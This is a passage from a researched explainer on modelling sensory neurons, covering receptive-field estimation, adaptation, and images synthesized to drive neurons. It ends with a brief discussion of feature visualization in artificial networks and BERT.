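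Each step changed the responses substantially. Many neurons in primary auditory cortex responded differently to the chirp with its background noise than to the clean chirp, although a person would describe both as the same bird. An experimenter with only the original recording would have attributed the whole response to the chirp, even though much of it depended on the noise.

A linear STRF could explain some of this. If the chirp falls outside a neuron's preferred frequencies and the noise falls inside them, removing the noise should greatly change the response. It's harder to explain with a linear model why faint additions so often changed the response to a much louder sound. The experiment also shows that, with natural stimuli, an experimenter may not know which part of a recording the neuron is responding to.

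### How a fixed neuron can have two STRFs

In most of these experiments, the same neuron has different STRFs for different sounds. As with the unit that squares its input, this doesn't prove that the neuron changed. In 2008, researchers at University College London showed mathematically and in simulations that a fixed neuron's STRF can differ between sounds even when no stimulus correlations need correcting, and can include frequencies that the neuron doesn't respond to.

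A small example shows how. Let $A$ be the level in one frequency band, which can be below average (−1), average (0) or above average (+1). Let $B$ be the level in a second band, either −1 or +1. The neuron hears only band $A$, and has a threshold, so its response is $A$ when $A$ is positive and zero otherwise. Now play it two sounds, each made up of four equally common moments:

| Level in band A | Response | Band B in sound 1 | Band B in sound 2 |
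|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | 1 | +1 | −1 |

In both sounds the correlation between $A$ and $B$ is exactly zero, so dividing out the correlations changes nothing. The best linear fits are

$$\hat r_1 = 0.25 + 0.5A + 0.25B \qquad\qquad \hat r_2 = 0.25 + 0.5A - 0.25B$$

Band $B$ has no effect on the neuron, but the first fit shows it as excitatory and the second as inhibitory. Each fit still perfectly predicts the response to the sound it was fitted to, as substituting the four rows confirms. When either fit is applied to the other sound, its correlation with the response falls from 1 to 0.33.

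The false weight appears because the two bands are uncorrelated but not independent. In sound 1, $B$ is high whenever $A$ is far from average in either direction. The linear fit can't bend at the threshold, so a weight on $B$ reduces its error. If $B$ varied independently of $A$, its weight would be zero. The London group concluded that an STRF reliably shows what a neuron responds to only when every part of the spectrogram varies independently. Even then it can miss something, as with a neuron that squares its input.

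Natural sounds are far from independent, so this is a serious problem for all the comparisons above. Laudanski's simulations used linear neurons, so they rule out errors that would affect a linear neuron but not the kind in this example. The low scores across sound classes don't help decide the matter either, because the toy neuron's score falls in the same way. Laudanski and colleagues attribute their result to the nonlinearity of cortical responses and don't claim that the neurons change their tuning.

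But the London result shows only that the extra frequencies could be false. It doesn't establish that they are false for any particular finch neuron, and some of them turn out to be real.

### Frequencies that matter only in combination

A pure tone can influence a neuron without making it fire. Suppose a neuron fires only when its total input exceeds 1, and its response equals the excess. A tone at its preferred frequency supplies 1.2, and a tone at a neighbouring frequency supplies 0.5. Alone, the preferred tone gives a response of 0.2 and the neighbouring tone gives none, so a tuning curve measured with single tones would leave out the neighbouring frequency. Together, the two tones give a response of 0.7, more than three times the response to the preferred tone alone.

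Physiologists call such influences extra-classical because they come from outside the receptive field measured with single tones. In 2011, researchers at Columbia University looked for them in the zebra finch midbrain by playing tones in pairs, and found that many neurons had hidden excitation or inhibition at neighbouring frequencies. They then compared these results with how each neuron's STRF changed between song and noise. Neurons whose excitatory range was wider for song had hidden excitation, while those whose range was narrower for song or didn't change had hidden inhibition.

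The tone pairs are better evidence than a difference between two STRFs, because they are a separate measurement and they predicted the direction of the change. They also fit with part of the London group's argument. In the Columbia group's simulations, a fixed threshold and fixed hidden inputs were enough to change the STRF, so both groups describe a neuron that stays the same while its STRF changes. They disagree about whether the extra frequencies in the STRF are real, and a pair of tones can settle that for a given neuron. Adding a tone in band $B$ would not affect the toy neuron, but it would change the firing of many of the finch neurons.

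Parts of a sound can interact in ways other than through a threshold. Any linear STRF assumes that a neuron's sensitivity to one part of a sound doesn't depend on the rest of it. *Input-Specific Gain Modulation by Local Sensory Context Shapes Cortical and Thalamic Responses* (2016) disputes this assumption and instead lets the sound around each part raise or lower the neuron's sensitivity to that part.

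The interaction may also take place between neurons. *Predictive Ensemble Decoding of Acoustical Features Explains Context-Dependent Receptive Fields* (2016) proposes that a group of neurons jointly reconstructs the sound, each contributing a fixed feature. When one neuron's feature accounts for part of the sound, the others respond less to that part. A neuron's STRF would then depend on which other neurons in the group the sound activates. Recording from one neuron at a time couldn't distinguish this hypothesis from the other explanations.

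### Models with more than one filter

The obvious remedy is to give the model several filters. A simple network model passes the sound through a set of filters $\mathbf{k}_j$, sets any negative outputs to zero, and adds up the rest with weights $w_j$:

$$\hat r = \sum_j w_j \max(\mathbf{k}_j\cdot\mathbf{s},\,0)$$

At any moment, only some of the filters are active, and the network is equivalent to a single filter, the weighted sum of the active ones. As the sound changes, different filters become active, so the equivalent filter changes even though the model's parameters stay fixed.

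*Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex* (2023) fitted a deep network to the responses of neurons in people listening to speech. The network explained more variance than a linear STRF in most units. The study then computed the linear filter equivalent to the network at each moment, called a dynamic STRF, and tracked how its strength, timing and shape changed. These filters give much more detail than a single STRF for all of speech, but they describe the fitted network, and another network that predicts the responses equally well might have different filters.

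Models with several filters also suggest that STRFs make neurons look simpler than they are. *Network Receptive Field Modeling Reveals Extensive Integration and Multi-feature Selectivity* (2016) fitted small networks to responses to natural sounds and found that cortical neurons probably combine sound over a wider range of times and frequencies than their STRFs suggest. If so, linear fits both include frequencies that don't matter and leave out ones that do.

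In *Composite receptive fields in the mouse auditory cortex*, Lu, Ang and colleagues (2023) tested mice with mouse ultrasonic calls and with starling song shifted up in pitch. Both sounds revealed receptive fields with several excitatory and inhibitory parts, even though starling song is of no use to a mouse. The rich structure of a natural sound may therefore matter more for finding those parts than what the sound means to the listener.

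*Sparse high-dimensional decomposition of non-primary auditory cortical receptive fields* (2025) instead changes the model's input from a spectrogram to an estimate of how primary auditory cortex represents the sound, as patterns of different widths and modulation speeds. It models ferret neurons beyond primary auditory cortex, recorded during artificial and natural sounds. A neuron that looks complicated in terms of frequency and time may be a fairly simple combination of these patterns. The model also receives the neuron's own recent spikes, which can improve its predictions without revealing more about which sounds drive the neuron. A fair test of whether the new description holds across sound classes would be to fit the model to artificial sounds alone, predict the responses to natural ones, and then do the reverse. The linear STRFs from guinea pigs scored 0.12 and 0.08 on that test.

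## Adaptation and whether the neuron or only the fitted model changes

The linear-nonlinear model captured 81% of the variance in a guinea pig ganglion cell's response, but it needs a new filter when the contrast (the spread of brightness values around their average) changes.

The fits to two sets of stimuli can differ because the neuron has adapted, but they can also differ when the neuron hasn't changed, as they did for the unit that squares its input. In that case, a better model would cover both sets. If the neuron does adapt, a full description also has to include how its recent input changes it.

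### Contrast and pattern adaptation in the retina

In 1997, Stelios Smirnakis and colleagues recorded from salamander and rabbit ganglion cells while changing the contrast of a flickering light but not its average brightness. Firing rates changed two- to fivefold and took seconds to settle, roughly a hundred times longer than the cells take to respond to light.

Carandini and colleagues explain why this makes responses to films hard to model. In many cells, a new filter is enough to account for a change of contrast, but in others the output curve changes too. Some measurements suggest that the filter changes within 10 to 100 milliseconds, while others suggest that it takes seconds. Contrast changes all the time in a film, so the model needs a rule for how the filter follows the contrast, as well as a filter for each contrast.

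Some ganglion cells also adapt to patterns. Toshihiko Hosoya, Stephen Baccus and Markus Meister reported in 2005 that a cell's receptive field changes after a few seconds in a new visual environment, making the cell less sensitive to the environment's most predictable features. After long exposure to vertical features, for example, such a cell would become more sensitive to horizontal ones. Among vertical stripes, the brightness at one point predicts the brightness directly above and below it, so a difference between those points is unusual. Pattern adaptation changes the shape of the cell's filter, whereas contrast adaptation mainly changes its strength and speed.

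### How the fly neuron H1 rescales speed

The clearest measurements of a change in strength come from H1, a neuron in the blowfly's visual system that fires when the scene moves horizontally in one direction and falls silent when it moves in the other. *Adaptive Rescaling Maximizes Information Transmission* (Brenner, Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck, 2000) describes an experiment in which a pattern moved at a randomly varying speed that averaged zero. The experimenters played the same 20 seconds of motion 180 times, then played it again with every speed doubled, which raised the standard deviation of the speed, $\sigma$, from 2.3° to 4.6° per second.

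The firing rate hardly changed. Its average rose from 69 to 75 spikes per second, and it went up and down at the same moments as before. When Brenner and colleagues divided the speed by its standard deviation and the firing rate by its average, the curves from the two versions lay on top of each other. With $s$ for the speed and $\bar r$ for the average rate, the result is

$$r = \bar r\; g\!\left(\frac{s}{\sigma}\right)$$

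where $g$ is the same curve in both cases. Suppose, with invented numbers and ignoring the small change in $\bar r$, that H1 fires at 40, 80 and 160 spikes per second when the speed is half, one and two standard deviations:

| Speed | Rate when σ = 2.3°/s | Rate when σ = 4.6°/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3°/s | 80 | 40 |
| 4.6°/s | 160 | 80 |

Expressing the tuning curve in standard deviations instead of degrees per second therefore makes it accurate for both ensembles rather than only one. It still fails for ensembles with speeds too fast for the cell to follow, because the rescaling breaks down there.

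Brenner and colleagues found the same thing with motion that changed about a hundred times faster, whose standard deviation they set to four values between 18° and 180° per second. For this motion, H1's response depended on the speed averaged over about 50 milliseconds and on the acceleration. The curves for both overlapped after rescaling, and the speed curves matched over roughly a thousandfold range of firing rates.

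They also tested whether the amount of rescaling was useful. A curve that is too steep keeps the neuron silent or near its maximum rate most of the time, while one that is too shallow uses little of the neuron's range, so noise hides the differences. Using the slow-motion data, they stretched or compressed the measured curve on a computer and calculated how much information the firing rate would then carry about the speed. The information was highest with the neuron's own curve.

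If rescaling made H1's response depend only on $s/\sigma$, downstream neurons could not distinguish slow motion in a calm setting from fast motion in a turbulent one. Fairhall, Lewen and colleagues (2000), in *Multiple Timescales of Adaptation in a Neural Code*, followed H1 as the spread of speeds changed during the experiment. The neuron's overall firing rate settled slowly, but the rescaling was much faster, taking about the minimum time needed to estimate the new spread from the stimulus. In a 2001 paper, the group reported that adaptation timescales ranged from tens of milliseconds to minutes, and proposed that the slow changes in firing rate carry the missing information about the spread.

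A neuron needs enough samples to estimate the spread of a stimulus, which limits how fast it can usefully adapt. An estimate of a standard deviation from $n$ independent samples of a bell curve has a typical relative error of about $1/\sqrt{2n}$, so 50 samples give an error of 10%. Collecting 50 samples takes half a second if the stimulus speed changes every 10 milliseconds, and 50 seconds if it changes every second. A neuron that adapted faster than this would be following chance fluctuations.

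H1 also adapts to light intensity and contrast, according to *Context dependent adaptation in a neural computation* (2025), and similar changes in sensitivity occur in other animals. *Population adaptation in efficient balanced networks* cites examples from the retina, the auditory system and later sensory areas, and notes that cortical neurons develop this adaptation as the animal matures. In ferret auditory cortex, Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues (2011) found that contrast gain control partly compensates for changes in how widely sound levels vary. A neuron's sensitivity depended mostly on the contrast near its preferred frequency and less on the contrast at more distant frequencies. The adjustment took around 100 milliseconds, about as long as the memory of a typical spectrotemporal receptive field, so it is hard to say whether such a neuron has changed or has just responded to the last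 tenth of a second of sound.

### A fixed rule that looks like adaptation

Two imaginary neurons each respond to the strength $c$ of a pattern in the neuron's receptive field, and respond less when the contrast $b$ of the surroundings is high. Neuron A uses the current value of $b$, so its response is $c/(1+b)$. Neuron B instead uses the average of $b$ over the last ten seconds. Neuron B adapts, while neuron A follows a fixed rule that involves only the current image.

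An experimenter shows noise in which $b$ is always 1, then a film in which $b$ is always 3. The pattern has strength 2 in both.

| Stimulus | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern during noise | 1 | 1 |
| Pattern during film | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One noise frame inserted into the film | 1 | 0.5 |

No amount of ordinary recording from noise and film could separate the two neurons. In both cases, a model that includes only $c$ would need one filter for noise and another, half as strong, for film. Three tests can do better:

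- **Insert the same probe in both contexts.** Neuron A responds identically to the noise frame wherever it appears, but neuron B's response depends on what came before. For a real neuron, the probe has to last longer than the neuron's ordinary memory, and the analysis should leave out its opening moments. Otherwise the end of the film will still be part of the input.
- **Follow the response after a switch.** When the film gives way to noise, neuron A changes at once, while neuron B takes ten seconds.
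- **Fit one model to both.** The formula $c/(1+b)$ predicts all of neuron A's responses without any change in its parameters. It fails for neuron B on the inserted frame.

This problem arises even for H1. In 2005, Alexander Borst, Virginia Flanagin and Haim Sompolinsky analysed the standard model of motion detection in flies, which compares the light at one point with the slightly delayed light at its neighbour. The model's response to a given speed weakens as the speed fluctuations grow, although none of its parameters change. Some of H1's rescaling could therefore come from the way flies compute motion. This explanation is less convincing for the slow experiment, because the speed there changed little within H1's integration time of at most 300 milliseconds.

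### Slow changes in cat V1

Tatyana Sharpee and colleagues tested whether the filter itself changed. For *Adaptive Filtering Enhances Information Transmission in Visual Cortex* (2006), they recorded from 40 simple cells in anaesthetised cats, alternating between white noise and films of a wooded area shot with a hand-held camera. Each presentation lasted about nine minutes, and the noise matched the films in average brightness and contrast.

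They searched for the most informative filter instead of using a spike-triggered average, and the choice mattered a great deal. For all 40 cells, the film filter found this way was closer to the noise filter than the one from the usual corrected average. Sharpee, Kenneth Miller and Michael Stryker confirmed in 2008 that methods designed for linear neurons exaggerate the difference between noise and natural filters. Some differences that earlier researchers found between filters from natural and artificial stimuli were therefore probably errors of estimation. (David, Vinje and Gallant's 2004 comparison of films and gratings used a linear method of this kind.)

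A smaller but statistically significant difference remained in every cell. Preferred orientation didn't shift systematically, and preferred spatial frequency shifted only slightly. The main change was in the cells' sensitivity to coarse patterns (low spatial frequencies). During films, the cells were less sensitive to coarse patterns that stay still, which are more common in films than in noise. They were more sensitive to coarse patterns flickering at 10 Hz, a rate at which noise had more power than the films at nearly all spatial frequencies. Later papers differ on whether films shifted the filters towards fine or coarse detail, perhaps because the answer depends on how fast the pattern changes.

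The direction of both changes fits a simple argument. Let $L(k)$ be a filter's sensitivity to spatial frequency $k$, and $P(k)$ the average strength of that frequency in the stimulus. If a filter is the best possible for noise, and both stimuli are Gaussian, the best filter for films satisfies

$$L_{\text{film}}(k)\,P_{\text{film}}(k) = L_{\text{noise}}(k)\,P_{\text{noise}}(k)$$

If a pattern is three times as strong in films, the neuron should be a third as sensitive to it. The filter's output then has the same statistics as before, so the neuron uses its limited range of firing rates equally well. Without the change, common coarse patterns would take up most of that range. But films aren't Gaussian. The cells also followed the rule only at low spatial frequencies, with no detectable change at middle and high ones.

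Each filter captured about 35% of the information in a spike when the experimenters applied it to the stimulus it came from, and less when they swapped the filters. This result doesn't prove that adaptation helps, because they had chosen each filter to carry the most information about responses to its own stimulus. Swapping would lower the score for any neuron whose best single filter differs between stimuli, including one with a complicated but fixed response. They checked that a simulated linear-nonlinear neuron with a fixed filter didn't show the effect, but that neuron is too simple to stand in for one with a complicated fixed response.

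They used timing to address this problem. Estimating a filter takes about five minutes of data, which is too long to track its changes directly. Instead, they estimated the filter from the second half of a film presentation, when the cell should have adapted, and measured how well it matched the cell's spikes at earlier times. If the cell follows a fixed rule, the match shouldn't change steadily over time. On average across cells, the match improved during films, with a time constant of 42 seconds. During noise it got worse, with a time constant of 22 minutes.

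This is good evidence that the neurons themselves changed. A fixed rule with a memory of a fraction of a second can't produce a trend that lasts for a minute. Firing rates stayed steady, so the cause wasn't a failing recording, and the statistics of the noise didn't change either. But the effect is weak. Most cells showed no significant trend individually, and the experimenters found no trend when they used the noise filter instead. The 22-minute figure is also an extrapolation, since a process that slow is only about a third complete after nine minutes.

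Almasi and colleagues, whose model allows several filters per cell, found a larger change, again in anaesthetised cats. They found about twice as many filters with natural scenes as with noise. Of the cells whose receptive fields they could map with both stimuli, 78% had more filters for natural scenes and 8% had more for noise.

The extra filters could appear without any adaptation if noise is simply a weaker stimulus than natural scenes. The cells Almasi and colleagues recorded fired 7.8 spikes per second during natural scenes and 4.4 during noise, so the scenes provided more data for the fit. When they matched the number of spikes, 83% of the cells that had shown extra filters still did.

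The other possibility is that noise seldom contains anything that resembles a cell's filters. One example filter's output varied about 3.5 times as widely during natural scenes as during noise, even though the contrast was matched. Almasi and colleagues therefore compared responses only over the range of filter outputs that both stimuli produced. Within that range, the extra filters affected firing during natural scenes but had no detectable effect during noise, and adding them to the noise model never improved its predictions. In 52 of 53 cells, a feature that drove the cell during both stimuli evoked more spikes during noise than it did at the same strength during natural scenes.

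These checks make it unlikely that the cells behaved the same way in both conditions and noise failed to reveal that behaviour, but they don't show that the cells adapted. Neuron A also responds more to a given pattern during noise, because noise lacks the strong surroundings of a film. Almasi and colleagues favour contrast adaptation but say they can't rule out suppression from outside the receptive field. They showed noise and natural scenes in separate blocks of about 14 minutes, with each image lasting a thirtieth of a second. Including a few shared probe images in every block, or measuring how responses changed after each switch, could help to distinguish adaptation from suppression.

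### Retinal models on natural scenes

The same uncertainty affects *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli* (2026), in which Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues analysed 172 ganglion cells from two marmoset retinas. They fitted linear-nonlinear models to the cells' responses to white noise and to a natural film with simulated eye movements. They then kept the spatial part of each filter, refitted the rest of the model to the other stimulus, and compared the result with a model fitted entirely to that stimulus.

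Each model did worse with the spatial filter from the other stimulus. When the noise model used the film filter, its correlation with the real responses fell by 0.08 to 0.20, depending on the cell type. When the film model used the noise filter, the correlation fell by only 0.02 to 0.08. Film filters had stronger surrounds in all four cell types, and larger centres in OFF midget cells.

Vystrčilová and colleagues conclude that the cells adapt. They argue that the film didn't simply give poorer estimates, since the filters estimated from noise lacked the surround that ganglion cells are known to have. They think this suggests that the cells don't use their surround during noise.

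A fixed surround could also be missing from a model fitted to noise. Suppose the surround averages the brightness of 100 squares and has an effect only when that average is more than 0.3 of a single square's standard deviation above grey. In white noise the squares are independent, so their average varies only a tenth as much as a single square and passes the threshold about once in 740 frames. In a film, neighbouring points have similar brightness. If all 100 squares were equally bright and their brightness followed the same bell curve as a single noise square, the average would pass the threshold 38% of the time. A linear-nonlinear model would have a surround when fitted to the film and almost none when fitted to the noise, although the cell had not changed.

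Efficient coding provides only limited support for adaptation here. In theory, a stronger surround should remove the correlations between neighbouring points in a film, leaving a signal with equal power at all spatial frequencies. An artificial filter designed for this got 88% of the way to equal power. The film filters of ON parasol cells got 10% of the way, compared with 3% for their noise filters, and the surrounds in the other three groups contributed almost nothing. Vystrčilová and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal way to separate real changes from differences in measurement would have been to show a third stimulus in both contexts, but they didn't have such data. The noise also came before the film, so slow changes in the isolated retina could have contributed to the difference between the filters.

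Other work on the retina shows that the form of the model is at least part of the problem. Alexander Heitman and colleagues (2016) tested a standard model, which begins with a single linear filter, on macaque parasol cells. It reproduced responses to white noise accurately but failed on natural images with simulated eye movements. It also failed when they fitted and tested it on natural images alone. Adaptation between noise and natural images can't explain this second failure, because that test involved no noise.

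Dimokratis Karamanlis and colleagues (2024) found that natural scenes with realistic shifts of gaze made ganglion cells in marmoset and mouse retinas fire together more than efficient coding would predict. Using models, they traced this to the way a ganglion cell combines its inputs. Suppose a cell has two inputs, one from each half of its receptive field, and each passes on increases in light but not decreases. If an edge makes one half brighter by 1 and the other half darker by 1, the total is $1 + 0 = 1$. A linear filter would add $+1$ and $-1$ and predict no response. The cell responds to fine detail because of a fixed property of its inputs that no single linear filter can represent.

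### Fitting one model to both stimuli

If a model fails because it is too simple, a more flexible one should predict responses to both artificial and natural stimuli. *Convolutional neural network models of the primate retina reveal adaptation* reports that neither deep networks nor linear-nonlinear models could accurately predict responses to natural films after training on noise, or to noise after training on natural films.

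This is weaker evidence for adaptation than it seems. Noise contains hardly any large bright areas or long edges, so training a network only on noise doesn't determine what it should predict for them. The network could fail on films even if the neuron followed a fixed rule. A fairer test would be to train one network on both stimuli and compare it with separate networks trained on each. If the shared network did as well, there would be no need to suppose that the neuron had changed. If it did worse, the neuron might have adapted, or the network might lack something, such as a long enough memory.

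How much of the stimulus history a model includes also affects what counts as a change in the neuron. David and colleagues proposed that synapses in ferret auditory cortex weaken with use. The rule for how transmitter runs down and recovers is fixed, but the amount available depends on recent sounds. The neuron therefore seems to adapt if the filter covers only the sound since the last burst, but follows one rule throughout if the model includes earlier bursts. Likewise, Neuron B's rule never changes if ten seconds of stimulus count as its input.

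For slow changes like those in cat V1, lengthening the filter isn't practical. Sharpee and colleagues used a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, so a filter that covered 42 seconds at 30 frames per second would need more than 320,000 weights. It would be much easier to keep the short filter and add a few slowly changing quantities, such as the recent strength of coarse patterns. Experimenters would then have to measure how quickly those quantities change, which they can't do with recordings from one unchanging stimulus.

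## Images synthesized to excite one neuron as strongly as possible

A network that predicts a neuron's responses can also help find the image that would excite the neuron most. A computer can search far more widely than Gross's group could in twelve hours with paper cut-outs. Researchers studying artificial networks had done such searches, known as feature visualization, since 2009. In 2019, three groups reported doing the same for neurons in living animals.

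### From a fitted network to an image

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Record a neuron's responses to several thousand natural images.
2. Train a network to predict those responses.
3. Start with a random image and keep changing its pixels so that the predicted response rises, until it stops rising.
4. Show the result to the same neuron, along with other images of equal brightness and contrast.

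The third step is called gradient ascent. If $\hat r(\mathbf{x})$ is the predicted response to image $\mathbf{x}$, each small step is

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{x} + \epsilon\,\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\,\hat r(\mathbf{x})$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\,\hat r$ gives, for each pixel, how much the prediction would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the step. The final image is the neuron's most exciting input. The search has to limit contrast, because otherwise it could raise the response just by making the same pattern stronger.

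For a linear-nonlinear neuron, this search would only recover the filter $\mathbf{k}$, because at a fixed contrast the weighted sum $\mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is largest when the image is proportional to $\mathbf{k}$. For the standard model of a complex cell, the most exciting image is a small patch of grating. If a neuron responds more strongly to some other pattern of equal contrast, neither model describes it fully.

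The fourth step is necessary because the synthetic image may look unlike anything in the training data. Turishcheva, Fahey and colleagues (2023), in *The Dynamic Sensorium competition for predicting large-scale mouse visual cortex activity*, trained networks on mouse V1 responses to natural films. Their best baseline's predictions correlated at 0.37 with the average responses to new films, but at only 0.24 for five other kinds of stimulus.

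### Corners and checkerboards in mouse V1

Researchers at Baylor College of Medicine, with colleagues in Tübingen, recorded over 2,000 V1 neurons in each of five awake mice. On the first day they showed 5,000 natural images once each and another 100 images ten times each. Overnight they fitted the network and synthesized images for 150 neurons per mouse whose responses were reliable and fairly easy to predict. Over the following days they showed the synthesized images to the same neurons.

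Many of the images contained sharp corners, checkerboards, curved strokes and irregular dotted textures, and didn't look like gratings. The table compares each neuron's response to its most exciting input with its response to other images chosen for it. The last three rows come from one mouse.

| Compared with | Neurons | Stronger response to most exciting input | Significantly stronger | Significantly weaker |
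|---|---|---|---|---|
| The neuron's linear filter | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best patch of grating | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best of 5,000 new natural images, cropped to match | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same natural image, uncropped | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

This is good evidence that grating patches are not the best stimulus for many of these neurons. The researchers used the network's predictions to choose the best grating patch for each neuron, so errors in those predictions could have made gratings look slightly worse than they are. But patches tuned by hand would have to be much better to reverse a result of 93 to 2.

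The best cropped natural images closely resembled the synthetic ones, which suggests that the odd patterns are common in natural scenes. But the fitted network predicted that only 1.6% of natural images would drive an average neuron to more than half of its response to the most exciting input, and only 0.04% (2 in 5,000) to more than three quarters.

When the researchers used the most exciting input as a set of weights to predict responses, it predicted them less accurately than the ordinary linear filter, even though it drove the neurons harder. A neuron's best stimulus can therefore differ from the image that best serves as a simple summary of its responses.

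### Macaque V4 and inferotemporal cortex

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used a deep network to design images for V4, a mid-level visual area, in macaques. The images pushed firing at chosen recording sites above its naturally occurring level. They also tried to drive one site strongly while keeping its neighbours inactive, in groups of 5 to 40 sites. This is a harder test because the network must also predict which images will leave the other sites inactive. The control was imperfect, but much better than anyone had achieved before.

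Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) later extended this kind of control to inferotemporal cortex in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*. They kept the stimulus closer to natural vision by altering what the animal was already seeing instead of building an image from scratch.

If the fitted network is wrong, its best image will be wrong too. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, avoided this problem by using the neuron's own firing to guide the search. Their generator, a network trained on over a million photographs, turned a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. Each experiment began with 40 grey textures. Once the neuron had been shown all 40, the computer kept the ten most effective lists and made 30 new ones by mixing and randomly altering the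 old ones, favoring those that had produced more firing. It repeated this for up to 250 generations, over one to three hours.

In 45 of 46 experiments, on six monkeys, firing to the synthetic images rose significantly over the generations, while firing to a fixed set of reference pictures stayed level or fell slightly. The strongest responses to synthetic and natural images differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the response to the synthetic image was stronger in 24 of these. However, a full run includes about 7,500 different synthetic images, so they had many more chances than the natural images to produce a high spike count by luck.

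The images synthesized for one neuron repeatedly contained a brown shape topped by a rounder pink or brown region with dark spots. Of 2,550 natural pictures shown to the same neuron, monkey faces and torsos excited it most. The synthetic images are consistent with that result, but it would be hard to guess "monkey" from them alone. Another neuron's image looks like a face mainly when the right half is covered. That half lay on the side of the visual field where the neuron responds least, so the neuron's firing did little to shape it, and a viewer has to know which parts to ignore.

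The generator also limits the search to pictures it can make. A search with a fitted network has more freedom, but depends on that network's predictions. Ponce and colleagues found that a neuron tended to respond more strongly to new pictures that more closely resembled its evolved image, as measured by an artificial network.

### Least exciting inputs

The same search can be reversed to find the image that lowers a neuron's firing most. This is informative only if the neuron normally fires enough for a drop to be detectable.

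Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, fitted networks to 453 neurons in macaque V1 and 394 in V4. They kept the neurons whose average responses the networks predicted with a correlation above 0.4, which were 98% in V1 and 52% in V4. For each of these, they synthesized the images predicted to excite it most and least. They also ran 1.2 million photographs through the networks to find those with the highest and lowest predicted responses.

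Most of these neurons (315 of 443 in V1 and 168 of 205 in V4) had a graded response to most images, rising above and falling below an elevated baseline, rather than staying nearly silent until their best stimulus appeared. Their least exciting inputs also contained clear patterns. In V1, these differed from the preferred pattern in orientation, stripe width or texture, not just in which stripes were light. In V4, they included particular contours and colour combinations.

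The least exciting input for a standard simple cell would be its most exciting input with the light and dark stripes exchanged. A standard complex cell would have no coherent least exciting input, because many unrelated images would leave it equally inactive. Neither prediction matches these results, so least exciting inputs provide information that most exciting inputs don't.

The evidence for the lower end is less direct, however. Karantzas and colleagues didn't show the synthesized least exciting inputs to the neurons. They checked that, among 75 or 150 test photographs, the one with the lowest predicted response tended to lower firing below baseline. They also confirmed the synthetic images with separately trained networks, but for V1 the second network had the same architecture as the first, so the two may share errors. Even an accurate network may not work like the neurons it predicts.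 *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) reports that prediction accuracy doesn't fully determine how models of mouse V1 represent images internally, and experimenters can synthesize images for which two such models predict different responses.

*Letting the neural code speak* (2026), which describes monkey neurons in words, argues that the most activating images alone would capture only half of the axis along which graded neurons respond. Karantzas and colleagues used both ends of this axis, scoring photographs by how similar they looked to a V4 neuron's most and least activating images. For graded neurons, the two scores explained 23% of the variance in the network's predicted responses, compared with 4% when random images replaced the most and least activating ones. Some of the remaining 77% may reflect a poor measure of similarity, but two example images clearly don't describe a neuron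 completely.

### Feature visualization in artificial networks

In an artificial network, a researcher can calculate a unit's gradient directly, without fitting a substitute model. The synthetic image can still mislead researchers about how the unit responds to ordinary photographs.

In 2021 Judy Borowski and colleagues tested how well such images help people predict a unit's responses. They showed participants some images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. Participants were right 82% of the time after seeing synthetic images and 92% after seeing natural ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The natural images had the advantage of resembling the test photographs, but that is a good reason to use them when the aim is to predict responses to photographs.

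Roland Zimmermann and colleagues set a harder task the same year. Participants judged which of two squares in a photograph, when covered, changed the unit's activation more. They were right 60% of the time with no example images, 68% with synthetic images and about 66% to 67% with other kinds of example, including natural ones. Synthetic images helped a little but had no clear advantage over photographs.

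Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* how poorly a synthetic image can reflect what a unit responds to in photographs. They added a small circuit to a network that classifies photographs. The circuit detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image, and a new unit in it copies an existing feather-responsive unit for photographs and a doughnut-responsive one for synthetic images. Synthesizing an image to excite the new unit as strongly as possible therefore produces a doughnut, although the unit responds to feathers in photographs. Rewiring the whole final layer in this way reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

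Nobody expects such a circuit to arise by accident. The second method Geirhos and colleagues used is more worrying because it needs no detector. Synthetic images usually activate units far more strongly than any photograph does, so they added a component that stays at zero throughout the natural range and dominates the response above it. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical best images, and accuracy did not change. A neuron could in principle have a similar component without anyone having designed it. The component would affect the response to images that push firing beyond natural levels, but would not affect natural vision.

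Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary network, using final-layer units whose correct labels they knew. In each layer, they compared the activity caused by a synthetic "cat" image with the activity caused by real photographs. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the synthetic image was about as similar to photographs of unrelated things as to photographs of cats, and its similarity to the cat photographs rose only in the last third.

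Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. This conclusion goes a little too far, since two images can activate different early units and still share the pattern that matters to a later one. But the result does mean that researchers can't assume the synthetic image and the photographs excite a unit for the same reason. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the method to suggest ideas, not confirm them, and always alongside natural examples. Other researchers have shown that an adversary can manipulate the natural examples too.

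### Optimized inputs for BERT

Text is harder to optimize than images because one word can't be changed gradually into another. Bäuerle and Wexler, in *What does BERT dream of?*, tried to solve this problem for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They let the input be a blend of words, then slowly forced the blend towards a single word at each position. They started from sentences that already activated the chosen neuron strongly, but often ended with gibberish that activated it less. In one case the best word was "hands", which the procedure had nearly eliminated early on. For another neuron the best word was "for", but the words closest to it in BERT's internal representation had little effect, so the search could not reach it through gradual improvements.

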